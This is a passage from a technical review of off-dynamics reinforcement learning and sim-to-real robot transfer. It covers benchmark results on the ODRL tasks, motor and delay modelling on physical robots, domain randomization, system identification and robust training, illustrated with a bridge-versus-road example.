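Lyu and colleagues built the ODRL benchmark because researchers studying off-dynamics learning often tested their methods on environments they had made themselves. Eighty of its tasks use four simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. The target environment multiplies friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restricts a joint, or changes the size of a limb or torso. In 18 more tasks, Ant has to cross a maze whose walls differ between the source and the target. The last 24 use a simulated hand that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball, and the target stiffens or shortens its fingers.

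In the main experiments, each method gets one million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, and the results average five random seeds. Other experiments replace one or both environments with recordings. The score is

100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random),

where J is the policy's return in the target and the other two terms are reference returns for a random policy and an expert.

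A low score does not always mean high regret. Hopper has the same expert reference, 3,234, at all eight gravity and friction levels, but a robot five times as heavy with the same motors can hardly hop as well, so a score of 9 there may be close to the best possible. On Ant with restricted ankles, several methods score above 100, so the reference isn't an upper limit.

### Pooled training and specialised methods

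ODRL's simplest baseline trains soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on batches drawn half from the source and half from the target, with no correction for the dynamics gap. Lyu and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere and that this baseline did well on many kinds of shift. They published their scores as charts, but *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) gives returns for eight of the tasks. The table shows these returns converted to scores, with that paper's own method, CIR, in the last column.

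| Task | Pooled SAC | DARC | PAR | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, friction × 0.5 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Walker2d, friction × 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Ant, friction × 0.5 | 69 | 76 | 86 | 93 |
| Walker2d, gravity × 0.5 | 53 | 60 | 64 | 72 |
| Ant, gravity × 0.5 | 22 | 9 | 44 | 33 |
| Ant, gravity × 5 | 73 | 25 | 76 | 81 |
| Ant, restricted ankles | 117 | 107 | 115 | 120 |
| Ant, much shorter legs | 23 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
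| Average | 56 | 49 | 64 | 66 |

Pooling works partly because the agent keeps collecting target data with its current policy. If the agent overvalues the bridge, it walks onto the bridge in the target environment, and its falls enter the data. Half of each batch still comes from the source, but in the bridge example, training on an equal mixture is enough to make the critic prefer the road.

DARC, which penalises source transitions that look unlike target ones, did worse than pooling on five of the eight tasks. It fell furthest behind on Ant with five times the gravity, probably because an agent can learn to avoid positions that a restricted ankle can't reach, but can't avoid gravity. The classifiers then classify every movement through the air as unlike the target, so the penalty gives little guidance about which action is better.

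CIR has the highest average, although none of its components were designed for a dynamics gap. It constrains the critic's internal representations and reuses each batch of data. Some of the progress credited to off-dynamics methods may therefore come from general improvements in learning. Combining CIR's network with PAR's penalty would test whether their gains add up.

*Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) includes a comparison missing from the table above, an agent trained only in the target environment. The source data are recorded, and the agent gets 40,000 steps in the target. Over 27 tasks, target-only training gave an average return of 878. Adding all the source data, along with a term that makes the policy imitate recorded actions, raised the average to 1,920. This simple combination beat H2O (1,783) and versions of VGDF (1,868) and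 PAR (1,803) with the same imitation term. It did slightly worse than target-only training on six tasks.

The paper's own method, CompFlow, averaged 2,193. It estimates the Wasserstein distance between the next states in the two environments, discards the source transitions with the largest distances, and rewards the agent for exploring the target where the distance is large. In all five tests of the exploration reward, the version without it came last or second to last, so collecting target data where the environments differ seems to matter. About 85% of CompFlow's total lead over pooling comes from the nine HalfCheetah tasks, which have the largest returns.

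When the agent learns only from recordings of both environments, it can't test its mistakes in the target, and the best specialised methods have a clearer lead. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports results for 32 gravity and friction tasks with one million source and 5,000 target transitions. Its clustering method, LoDADA, had an average score of 37.7, ahead of DmC at 32.7, OTDF at 31.5 and IQL on pooled data at 28.0. DARA, the offline version of DARC, scored 27.7, about the same as IQL on pooled data.

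LoDADA's lead comes partly from filtering the source data and partly from a term that keeps its policy close to the actions recorded in the target data. On eight of the tasks, adding this term to pooled IQL raised the average score from 34.4 to 36.4, while full LoDADA reached 39.6. On the four of these that change HalfCheetah's friction, LoDADA did no better than plain pooling. LoDADA had the best score on 18 of the 32 tasks, so ODRL's finding that no method is best on every task still holds. ODRL's finding that pooling is competitive holds for older specialised methods, but the best recent ones beat pooling on average.

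### Better recordings, worse policies

Lyu and colleagues also found that source data from a more skilled policy does not reliably produce a better policy in the target environment. The CompFlow experiments confirm this. Pooled training with imitation had an average return of 2,294 with source data from all stages of a mediocre policy's training, 2,053 with data from the finished mediocre policy, and 1,413 with a mixture of mediocre and expert data. On HalfCheetah with changed friction, its return fell from 7,799 with the first dataset to 4,185 with the last. CompFlow's own average also fell, from 2,357 to 1,896.

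The exact formula for the performance gap suggests part of the reason. A critic needs accurate values in the states that the policy visits in the target. A robot that slips there reaches positions that rarely appear in data from a skilled source policy, whereas data from early training include many stumbles. The imitation term may also hurt performance by pulling the policy towards actions that suit the source's dynamics, an effect the formula doesn't cover. Lyu and colleagues found that with expert source data, methods that lower the values of unrecorded actions can beat those that imitate, which supports the second explanation.

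Target data from a more skilled policy can also lower scores. In the LoDADA experiments, replacing mediocre target recordings with expert ones lowered the scores of all six methods tested on HalfCheetah with five times the friction, including a drop from 49 to 18 for pooled IQL. On Ant with doubled gravity, the same replacement raised LoDADA's score from 46 to 76. The environments stayed the same, so value-weighted mismatch alone does not predict either change.

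### Mazes and dexterous hands

No method achieved a meaningful return in ODRL's mazes when the agent had to learn by acting in both environments. The agents failed mostly because of poor exploration, although Lyu and colleagues take the result as evidence that adapting to new obstacles is hard. SAC failed to reach the goal even after five million steps of training in the target maze itself, where there was no dynamics gap. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so an agent that never gets there learns a value of about zero everywhere, and the value-weighted mismatch is also about zero, however many walls have moved.

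Later results support this explanation and show that ODRL's finding does not extend to learning from good recordings. These recordings include successful routes, so the agent doesn't have to find the goal by chance. In the LoDADA experiments, pooled IQL reached the goal in about 63% of attempts across six medium-sized mazes, and LoDADA in 66% to 69%, depending on the source data.

Exploration is only part of the difficulty in the hand tasks. SAC also failed to learn them after five million steps in the target environment, and neither PAR nor VGDF did well. Yet DARC, which uses SAC as its learning algorithm, did comparatively well. Lyu and colleagues often saw PAR severely overestimate values on these tasks and attribute this to its reward penalties. That may explain why PAR failed, but it doesn't explain why DARC did better.

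### How well the size of a shift predicts harm

The table shows how pooled IQL performed in the LoDADA experiments when friction changed. Each cell gives the approximate return, calculated from the published score and reference values, with the score in brackets.

| Robot | Friction × 0.1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,660 (24) | 4,930 (68) | 4,640 (43) | 4,850 (49) |
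| Walker2d | 200 (6) | 2,880 (68) | 3,780 (73) | 280 (5) |
| Ant | 4,230 (55) | 4,760 (59) | 640 (18) | 50 (8) |
| Hopper | 830 (26) | 780 (25) | 300 (10) | 230 (8) |

Cutting Ant's friction to a tenth hurt performance far less than doubling it. The Walker2d policy still worked at half and double the friction but failed at both extremes, while the HalfCheetah policy never failed. One difference is that Walker2d's episode ends when it falls, whereas HalfCheetah's continues whatever happens. As in the bridge example, the same error does more harm if the agent can't recover from it.

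The HalfCheetah row also shows how the score can mislead. The return was about twice as high at one-tenth friction as at half friction, but the score was only about a third as high, because the reference expert earned 41,697 at one-tenth friction and 7,357 at half friction.

The size of a shift partly predicts performance. Across gravity and friction on all four robots, pooled IQL averaged 36 at the two milder levels and 20 at the two extreme ones. In 12 of 16 comparisons within one robot, one property and one direction, the larger change led to the lower score. Size predicts performance much less well when the direction or the property differs. Ant's pooled SAC return was 683 at half the normal gravity and 4,470 at five times the normal gravity, although the increase changes the acceleration of a falling body eight times as much as the decrease.

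A possible explanation is that pushes learned under normal gravity throw the lighter Ant into the air. The standard task ends the episode if the Ant's torso rises too high, so a small error in each step could cause a large loss of value. Stronger gravity keeps the robot on the ground. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by measuring how the episodes end.

The results for joint restrictions are easier to explain. Lyu and colleagues note that almost all methods did well on Ant with the most severe ankle restriction. Within the permitted range, the joint behaves as it did in the source environment, so a gait that stays in that range encounters almost no mismatch.

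Some methods did better under a larger shift, with no obvious explanation. In the LoDADA experiments, all seven methods scored higher on HalfCheetah with a torso a fifth of its normal size than with one half its normal size. Pooled IQL, for example, scored 31 with the smaller torso and 2 with the larger one. On the door task, six of the seven methods did better with the more severely restricted fingers. Normalisation did not cause this difference, because the door task's reference values are identical at both levels. But the target recordings differ between levels, and better recordings may have made up for the larger shift.

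### One policy under a changing parameter

ODRL trains agents anew for each target, so their scores do not measure how one fixed policy performs as the target moves away from the source. Older experiments tested this directly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots with standard masses and friction, then tested them with other values. The return of ordinary policies fell significantly as friction moved away from its training value. Policies trained against an adversary that disturbed the robot lost less return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) varied mass and friction together and also found that the performance of its robust policies declined more slowly than that of the baselines. Such tests remain standard. For example, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies torso mass and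 friction, as the 2017 paper did, to avoid picking changes that favour its own method.

Whether the return declines gradually or collapses depends on the task. On the bridge it declines gradually, because the return depends smoothly on the transition probabilities. The policy that crosses has a return of 0.739 at a risk of 1% per step, 0.603 at 3%, 0.489 at 5%, 0.285 at 10% and 0.088 at 20%.

A delay that exists only in the target environment can make a policy fail completely. Suppose a controller measures how far a robot is from its path and corrects 120% of the error at each step. Without delay, it overshoots slightly and the error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. If each correction instead responds to the robot's position one step earlier, the error grows by about 10% per step on average and is roughly a hundred times as large after 50 steps. A controller that corrects 90% of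 the error remains stable with the same delay.

*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) describes an early experiment that moved HalfCheetah policies from one physics engine to another and added 50 milliseconds of latency in the target. The experiment used a single delay, so it cannot show the delay at which performance collapses.

Reduced joint torque can also cause a policy to fail. *RoboAda* (2026), which adapts robot policies during use, shows a simulated arm whose second joint delivers 80% of its normal torque. The unadapted policy plans the right route but runs out of time after 520 steps, while the adapted one finishes in 217. This is a single illustrative episode, so it doesn't show how often a 20% loss of torque causes failure.

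Published curves can hide such collapses. If ten training runs produce policies that fail abruptly at ten different friction levels, their average return declines smoothly. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reduces the results further, to the area under the curve of return against shift size. A policy that scores 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 at five increasing shifts has the same area as one that scores 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0, but the second is better for an engineer who expects a small shift. Plots of individual policies are therefore more useful than either summary.

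### Source scores and target scores

Lyu and colleagues also compared learning curves in the source and the target on two tasks, Ant with changed friction and Walker2d with a restricted foot joint. On the Ant task, VGDF did well in the target but poorly in the source. DARC and a version of SAC that weights source data by estimated probability ratios showed the opposite pattern. Most other methods did well in both. Lyu and colleagues conclude that source performance does not reliably indicate target performance.

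The paper's text gives the Ant task's friction as half the normal level, but the plot's label gives it as five times normal. Five times seems more likely, because the plot's scale for target returns ends at 2,500, while pooled SAC, DARC and PAR all had returns above 5,600 at half friction in the CIR experiments.

In the bridge example, an agent that correctly takes the road earns less in the source than one that takes the bridge, so a method that adapts well to the target may have to give up some return in the source. This could explain VGDF's pattern. DARC's result is harder to explain this way, because its reward correction should also have discouraged behaviour that works only in the source.

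This evidence is thin, with only nine learning curves in each environment and no calculated correlation. It also compares algorithms with different objectives. The two scores might correlate more closely among policies trained only for source return. The later studies of CIR, CompFlow and LoDADA compare methods by their performance in the target environment, so they neither confirm nor contradict this finding.

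## Experiments on physical robots

Researchers can change the simulator, train a second policy and run both policies on the same robot, since they can't set a real robot's friction or motor delay as they can in a simulated target. If only the simulated dynamics changed, any systematic difference in real performance comes from P_src. Few studies keep everything else fixed, and most of those that come close concern the motors.

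### Motors and delay

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained policies for Minitaur, a four-legged robot whose eight motors drive its legs without gears. In the unmodified simulator, commands took effect at once, and the motors stayed stable under aggressive control settings that make real motors oscillate. A policy trained there walked slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately. The team measured the real delays and added them to the simulator. These were 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy. The team also modelled how a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. Without this, controllers that worked in simulation often left the real robot sinking towards the floor or unable to lift its feet.

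To test the changes on a trotting gait, Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers for each version of the simulator and ran the three with the highest simulated returns on the robot, three times each. Controllers from the unmodified simulator did badly on the robot, even those that had learned to recover their balance from random pushes during training. Controllers trained with the pushes in the corrected simulator earned similar returns in simulation and on the robot. Tan and colleagues report that controllers failed if the simulator left out either the motor model or the delay, but they give no scores for those tests. With both corrections, the real Minitaur trotted at 0.60 metres per second, compared with 0.50 in simulation, and galloped at 1.18, compared with 1.34.

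ANYmal, a four-legged robot, is harder to model because its motors move the joints through springs. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained walking policies with three different models of these actuators, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. In the ideal model, the actuators produced any torque instantly. The analytical model combined the actuator's own control code with measured parameters, and the team spent more than a week tuning it. The learned model was a small neural network fitted to less than four minutes of recordings from the robot.

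Policies trained with the ideal or the analytical model made ANYmal's legs shake violently, and the robot fell before completing a step. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without a failure. Hwangbo and colleagues don't report the number of trials for the failed policies, but a difference this large is convincing even with few trials. The network's average torque error rose from 0.74 newton-metres on data like its training data to 0.97 when a trained policy chose the movements, compared with 5.74 for the ideal model.

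A wrong actuator model can send a robot off course without making it fall. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, trained one policy for miniPi, a small legged robot, with the simulator's default actuator model and another with a model fitted to recorded joint movements. Over 10 runs, the default policy travelled 1.12 metres on average and veered 109 degrees off course, while the policy trained with the fitted model travelled 1.64 metres and veered 27 degrees. The results varied too little between runs for chance in the runs to explain the difference, but its size might have changed if a second pair of policies had been trained.

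Kovalev and colleagues also compared their fitted model with one built from torque measurements at steady speeds on a test bench. On new recordings of a single actuator, the bench model's error in the joint angle was 14.2 milliradians and the fitted model's was as low as 7.5. Effects that appear only while the speed is changing may account for much of the difference, but the bench data also covered heavy braking poorly because high loads kept damaging the shaft.

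In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) changed the robot instead of the simulator. They rewrote the low-level motor control so that each joint responds like the simple motor in the simulation, which moves P_tar towards P_src. A policy trained in simulation made a seven-joint arm trace a figure of eight five times with each controller. The gripper's average deviation from its simulated path was 37 millimetres with the factory controller, 4.7 with a hand-tuned conventional controller, 2.6 with the new controller, and 1.3 when the new controller also estimated and cancelled disturbances such as friction.

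This experiment isolates one cause more cleanly than any of the others, because only the motors' response changed. Ordinary tuning removed 87% of the deviation, so much of the gap came from a factory controller that nobody had adjusted. However, the score measures only resemblance to the simulation, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail because of a 37-millimetre error. The team also tested the new controller on a wheeled robot climbing a slope and on a walking humanoid, but did not compare it with another controller on either robot.

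### Corrections learned from a humanoid

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, to copy athletic movements from videos of people. They learned an adjustment to the simulated robot's commands that made its motion match recordings of the real robot, instead of modelling the motors. They then continued training the policy in the adjusted simulator.

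The team planned to correct all 23 joints, which would have taken more than 400 recorded movements. But the movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore used 100 recordings to correct only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to simulate. The average position error of the body fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres during a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres during a one-legged celebration that was not in the recordings.

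The paper does not report the number of runs behind the comparison, and the researchers chose two movements with an obvious gap. The corrected policy had also trained for longer than the original. In a test between two simulators, extra training with random noise added to the commands also reduced the error, but less than the learned correction did. The real-robot test did not include a policy trained with random noise for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice under disturbances.

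When Yamamori and colleagues tried ASAP on their arm, it did little better than the factory controller. They trained its correction on single steps of a sixtieth of a second, whereas Gao and colleagues got the best policies from corrections trained over one-second stretches. Errors that are hard to detect in a single step can add up over many, so the arm experiment may have tested a weak form of the method.

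### Varying the simulated dynamics

Domain randomization requires a wide enough range of robot models rather than one accurate model. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it to train a Fetch robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters and calibrated the simulator very little. On the real robot, a policy without memory succeeded in none of 10 trials after training with fixed dynamics, but in 8 of 12 after training with varied dynamics. A policy with memory, which can infer the dynamics from recent movements, succeeded in 25 of 28. The researchers then trained more policies with memory, each time holding one property fixed or removing the sensor noise. The counts in the table are calculated from their published success rates.

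| Training in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Everything varied | 25 of 28 |
| Masses of the arm's links fixed | 14 of 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 5 of 17 |
| No sensor noise | 3 of 12 |

Timing mattered a great deal, although the random extra wait averaged only 1 to 8 milliseconds per 40-millisecond step. The effect of the link masses is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time.

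The table shows which variations helped, but not necessarily which simulated properties were wrong. A policy trained with noisy sensors or irregular timing can't rely on any exact response, so it may also cope better with errors in friction or motor strength. Hwangbo and colleagues tested a cause more directly by replacing a motor model.

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a harder task. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row, without dropping it. Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand. Like the agent on the bridge, the hand can fail at every step. The last column of the table estimates the risk per rotation by dividing the number of failures by the number of attempted rotations, which assumes that every rotation is equally risky.

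| Training in simulation | Median rotations in a row | Approximate risk of failure per rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 13 | 5% |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 6% |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 22% |
| Without added effects that the simulator lacks | 2 | 22% |
| No variation at all | 0 | 48% |

In simulation, the fully varied policy had a median of 50 rotations, the maximum, and a failure risk of about 0.6% per rotation. On the physical hand, varying the dynamics cut the risk to about a tenth of its level without variation, but the risk was still about eight times as high as in simulation. The five policies took turns on the same hand, which was sensible because the hand often broke and repairs changed how it behaved.

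The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downwards. A policy trained with that joint locked reached a median of 28.5 rotations. Sometimes the block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. With an eight-sided prism instead of the block, the median was 30 in simulation and 5 on the real hand.

The effect of training without sensor noise depended on how the block was tracked. With motion capture, used in the trials above, leaving out the noise did no clear harm. With cameras, it lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Anyone who tested only with cameras could easily have blamed part of that loss on the hand's physics.

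### Random forces instead of varied parameters

Choosing ranges for dozens of parameters takes work, and Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested whether that work is worthwhile in *Crossing the Gap*. They trained a Sawyer arm for three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck, and tilting a plate so that an object slides to a target. One alternative they tested kept the simulator's parameters fixed and applied random forces to the arm and the objects. The table gives success rates in simulation and on the real arm for policies without memory. The real rates come from 21 runs each for reaching and pushing, and 7 for sliding.

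| Training in simulation | Reaching, simulated / real | Pushing, simulated / real | Sliding, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dynamics | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Varied parameters | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 99% / 71% | 64% / 38% | 56% / 0% |

Random forces took a few hours to tune, whereas varied parameters took several days. The advantage of random forces on reaching could be chance, which would produce a difference that large about one time in six. Their advantage on pushing is too large to be chance. But the policy trained with varied parameters succeeded at pushing only 55% of the time in its own simulator, so it had partly failed to learn the task before transfer. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces do at least as well with limited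 tuning.

In the sliding task, the policy trained with fixed dynamics dropped the object in every real run. The policy trained with varied parameters never dropped it but never got it to the target. The policy trained with random forces had the only success, in one run of seven, and dropped the object in four. Counting only drops would have ranked the varied-parameters policy first, although it succeeded no more often than the fixed-dynamics policy.

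The study's results on memory contradict those of the two earlier studies. With random forces, a policy with memory reached the target point in only 10% of real runs, compared with 86% without memory. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds are too short for a policy to work out the dynamics. But memory helped in Peng and colleagues' experiments, where training episodes lasted about 4 seconds. Their arm acted 25 times a second instead of 10, which gave the policy somewhat more evidence. A policy with memory can also learn patterns in the simulated motion that the real arm doesn't reproduce. This would explain why the reaching policies with memory were nearly perfect in simulation but poor on the arm.

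### Recurring causes

Motors and timing are recurring sources of the gap in these studies, on both legged robots and arms. A 2024 survey, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, calls actuator dynamics a dominant source of modelling error and contact another important one. The survey cites the Minitaur and ANYmal experiments, so it is not independent evidence, but more recent work on manipulation supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that transfer fails without an accurate model of the robot's dynamics and actuation, even if the geometry matches. *Beyond Binary* (2026), on dexterous manipulation, fits each simulated joint's stiffness, damping and friction to recorded movements.

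The amount of modelling a motor needs depends on its design. Equations and a measured delay were enough for Minitaur's gearless motors but failed for ANYmal's actuators, which contain springs. In Yamamori and colleagues' arm, the motor turns 99 times for each turn of the joint, which multiplies the effects of friction and play in the gears.

Errors in mass seem to do less harm. ANYmal's policies were trained with the mass of each part varied by up to 15%. They kept working for more than three months while the team added about 2 kilograms of equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. The team observed this during ordinary use, without a controlled comparison. *TAM* (2026) warns that learned actuator models may need refitting when the payload or hardware falls outside the range covered by the recorded data.

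How a robot fails gives some clue to the cause. Violent shaking suggests a mismatch in delay, sinking legs suggest that the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, and a dropped or jammed object suggests a mismatch in contact. These clues are not conclusive. For example, the wrist joint whose tilting made the hand drop its block also carried the heaviest load, so the cause may have been a weak motor rather than contact.

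### Why walking transfers more easily than manipulation

Legged robots now often walk using policies with no real-world training, an approach called zero-shot transfer. This transfer is less reliable for manipulation that involves a lot of contact. The experiments fit this pattern, but none applied the same correction to both kinds of task, so the explanation for the difference is partly inference.

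One reason is that walking tolerates larger errors. Minitaur's trot counted as a success even though it was 20% faster than in simulation. A puck that travels 20% too far on a 30-centimetre push stops 6 centimetres beyond the target. Peng and colleagues would have counted that as a success, because they allowed an error of 7 centimetres, but Valassakis and colleagues allowed only 3. This may partly explain why their success rates for pushing with varied parameters differed, at 89% and 33%. The gap reappears when a legged robot has to be precise, as in the G1's athletic movements.

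Manipulation also involves more unknowns than walking. An engineer can weigh a robot's legs in advance, but every new object has its own shape, mass and friction. A grasp also involves several contacts at once, any of which may stick or slip, while the contact between feet and a hard floor is simpler. Contact matters more for walking on soft ground, and the 2024 survey describes a robot that did better on terrain such as beach sand after training with a model of yielding ground. The difficulty of transfer may therefore depend on how sensitive a task is to the details of contact, whichever limbs perform it. Drone racing fits this account, since a drone in flight touches nothing, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulation with a key role in policies that beat human champions.

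Contact can't be the whole explanation, because policies also fail at reaching, which involves none. After training with fixed dynamics, the Sawyer arm's reaching policy succeeded in only 19% of real runs when it had to stop within a centimetre of the target. A walking robot can tolerate motor errors that are large at that scale. After careful fitting, the simulated joints in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* still differed from the real ones by up to about 2 degrees on average. An error of 2 degrees at a joint half a metre from the gripper moves the gripper by 1.7 centimetres. Many of the legged robots whose policies transfer well also have motors with low gear ratios, whose torque is easier to simulate, so some of locomotion's advantage may come from the hardware.

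### Tuning, selection and missing results

Results reported as zero-shot transfer can still depend on what engineers learned from earlier tests on the robot. ANYmal's policy for getting up after a fall worked on the first attempt, but the team had relaxed the limits on joint speed before it succeeded from all nine starting positions. Valassakis and colleagues allowed themselves up to two rounds of adjustment after real-world tests, and they criticise other papers for underplaying such work. A team with only one chance to deploy a policy is likely to see a lower success rate than the published ones.

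Repeated trials of one policy also don't measure the variation between training runs. While developing Minitaur's trot, Tan and colleagues found that some policies transferred and others did not, although all had trained in the corrected simulator with random pushes. They reduced the problem by removing the motor angles from the policy's input, leaving only the body's tilt and rate of rotation. This lowered the policy's return in simulation but raised it on the robot. The block-turning comparison tested one policy for each kind of training, so its 10 trials can't show how much retraining would have changed the ranking.

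The worst failures may not be scored at all. One of the pushing policies in the Sawyer study was too dangerous to run, so the results list a dash for it instead of a zero. Nobody knows how many failed transfers went unpublished. Breakages also limit what researchers can test. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of two simulators, the G1's knees and ankles needed the largest corrections, but after the robots broke, only the ankle correction was tested on a real robot.

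## Choosing a response to a measured gap

An engineer who has found a gap can make the source more accurate, train the policy on a range of dynamics, train a policy that infers the dynamics while it runs, or correct the trained policy with data from the target. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend combining these: reduce the gap as far as possible, choose a training method that handles what remains, test the policy on the robot, adjust the simulator to the result and retrain. How much effort each step deserves depends on what the engineer can measure and on whether the robot can recover from a mistake.

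### Making the source more accurate

System identification searches for the simulator parameters that best reproduce recordings from the target. For the bridge, the only parameter is the risk of a fall. If 100 recorded bridge steps include 10 falls, the estimated risk is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 18%. The road is better at every risk above 2%, so the agent trained in the corrected simulator takes the road, and a more precise estimate would not change that choice. Two falls in 20 steps give the same estimate, but the interval then runs from 1% to 32%, so the bridge could still be better.

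A parameter can be estimated only from recordings that depend on it. Recordings of slow walking, for example, contain little information about how the motors behave at high torque. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) therefore uses a two-stage method. It first estimates the parameters from movements produced by existing policies, then chooses the command sequences that maximise Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data depend on the parameters. On the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid G1, this method gave better tracking and task performance than domain randomization or simpler identification methods.

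System identification can also correct a simulator that makes a task harder than it is in reality. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a simulated robot with default motor parameters gradually fell over while the real one walked. With fitted parameters, the simulated robot walked too. Training in the uncorrected simulator would have discouraged a gait that works on the real robot.

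The method fails if no setting of the parameters can reproduce the cause. The fit may then distort friction, say, to imitate a missing delay, which works at the recorded speeds and goes wrong at others. A learned residual model avoids this by adding a correction to the simulator's prediction,

s' = f_sim(s,a) + g(s,a),

where g is usually a neural network trained on the differences between simulated and recorded next states. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a fast quadrotor drone, for which a network supplied the forces and torques that an aerodynamic model had left out. Other residual models correct the command before it enters the simulator, as the ankle correction for the G1 did. Like a learned world model, g is open to exploitation away from its training data, so the engineer should check it against new recordings of the trained policy.

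A corrected simulator can also go out of date unnoticed, because agents that all take the road never find out that the bridge has been repaired. Parikh and colleagues show that refitting to routine data is enough when the change shows up in those data and has stopped. Otherwise someone has to try the action that looks worse in the simulator, and they prove that such a test can't be done without some loss. If the risk is still 10%, five test crossings lose 5 × 0.383 = 1.9 in return. If the bridge now has a 1% risk, each later crossing gains 0.071. With even odds of a repair, the expected gains make up for the expected loss over about 30 journeys. When a wrong action would cause a large loss and there may have been no change, Parikh and colleagues prefer experimenting on a few units to having all of them explore.

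### Training for a range of dynamics

Domain randomization draws the simulator's parameters afresh for each episode and maximises the average return. If the risk on the bridge is uniform between 0 and 5%, the bridge's average value is

0.98^10 × (1 − 0.95^11) / (11 × 0.05) = 0.641,

which is less than the road's 0.668, so the agent takes the road. If the range is 0 to 4%, the average is 0.672 and the agent takes the bridge. Neither range contains the target's 10%, so the wider one leads to the right route by luck.

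| Training | Score of the bridge | Route | Regret if the real risk is 10% | Regret if the bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 0–4% | 0.672 | Bridge | 0.383 | 0 |
| Average over 0–5% | 0.641 | Road | 0 | 0.149 |
| Worst case over 0–10% | 0.285 | Road | 0 | 0.149 |
| Identification with enough data | True value | Better one | 0 | 0 |

Randomization needs no target data in principle, but someone has to choose the ranges. Kovalev and colleagues note that the real system may lie outside them, and that heavy randomization can do worse than mild randomization. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses a recorded target log to decide when the range is wide enough. The method trains several critics to agree on data from the current simulators and to disagree on data from more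 strongly randomized ones. If the critics disagree about the target log, the method widens the range and continues training.

This avoids risky trials, but agreement between critics is weak evidence of safety. A log that covers only the road would pass the test however dangerous the bridge is. The paper also includes a proposition that any change in the dynamics parameters changes the critic's values by at least a proportional amount. This is not true in general, because moving the agent to different but equally safe planks changes the dynamics without changing any value.

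Worst-case training replaces the average with a minimum. A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics instead of a single P, and the aim is the policy with the highest value of

min over P in U of J_P(π).

If the set allows the worst dynamics for each state and action independently, a property called rectangularity, the problem can be solved step by step with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over P in U(s,a) of Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

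If the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, the bridge is worth 0.285 in the worst case, so the agent takes the road. It would do so even if the real bridge were perfectly safe, with a regret of 0.149. Any range that extends above 2% leads to the same choice, however unlikely the upper end is.

Rectangularity makes the calculation tractable but can include combinations of risks that can't occur. Suppose wind raises the risk to 3% on either the first five steps or the last five, never both, and the other steps are safe. The bridge is then worth 0.702 and is the better route. A rectangular set allows a 3% risk on all ten steps, which lowers the bridge's value to 0.603, so the agent takes the road.

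The shape of the uncertainty set matters more than its size. An engineer who knows only that the simulator's total variation error is at most 0.09 might allow that much error everywhere. In the worst case, each step on the bridge then carries a 10% risk and each step on the road a 9% risk, but the road has twice as many steps. The road's worst-case value is 0.101, compared with 0.285 for the bridge, so the robust agent crosses the bridge. If the set allowed large errors only where the simulator's accuracy is in doubt, the agent would take the road.

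When a problem is too large for this calculation, adversarial training approximates it by training a second agent to disturb the first. This also needs no target data, but the disturbances have to resemble the real mismatch. An adversary that pushes a robot's torso does not prepare the policy for delayed motor commands. An adversary that is too strong can prevent the policy from learning the task.

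### Letting the policy detect the dynamics

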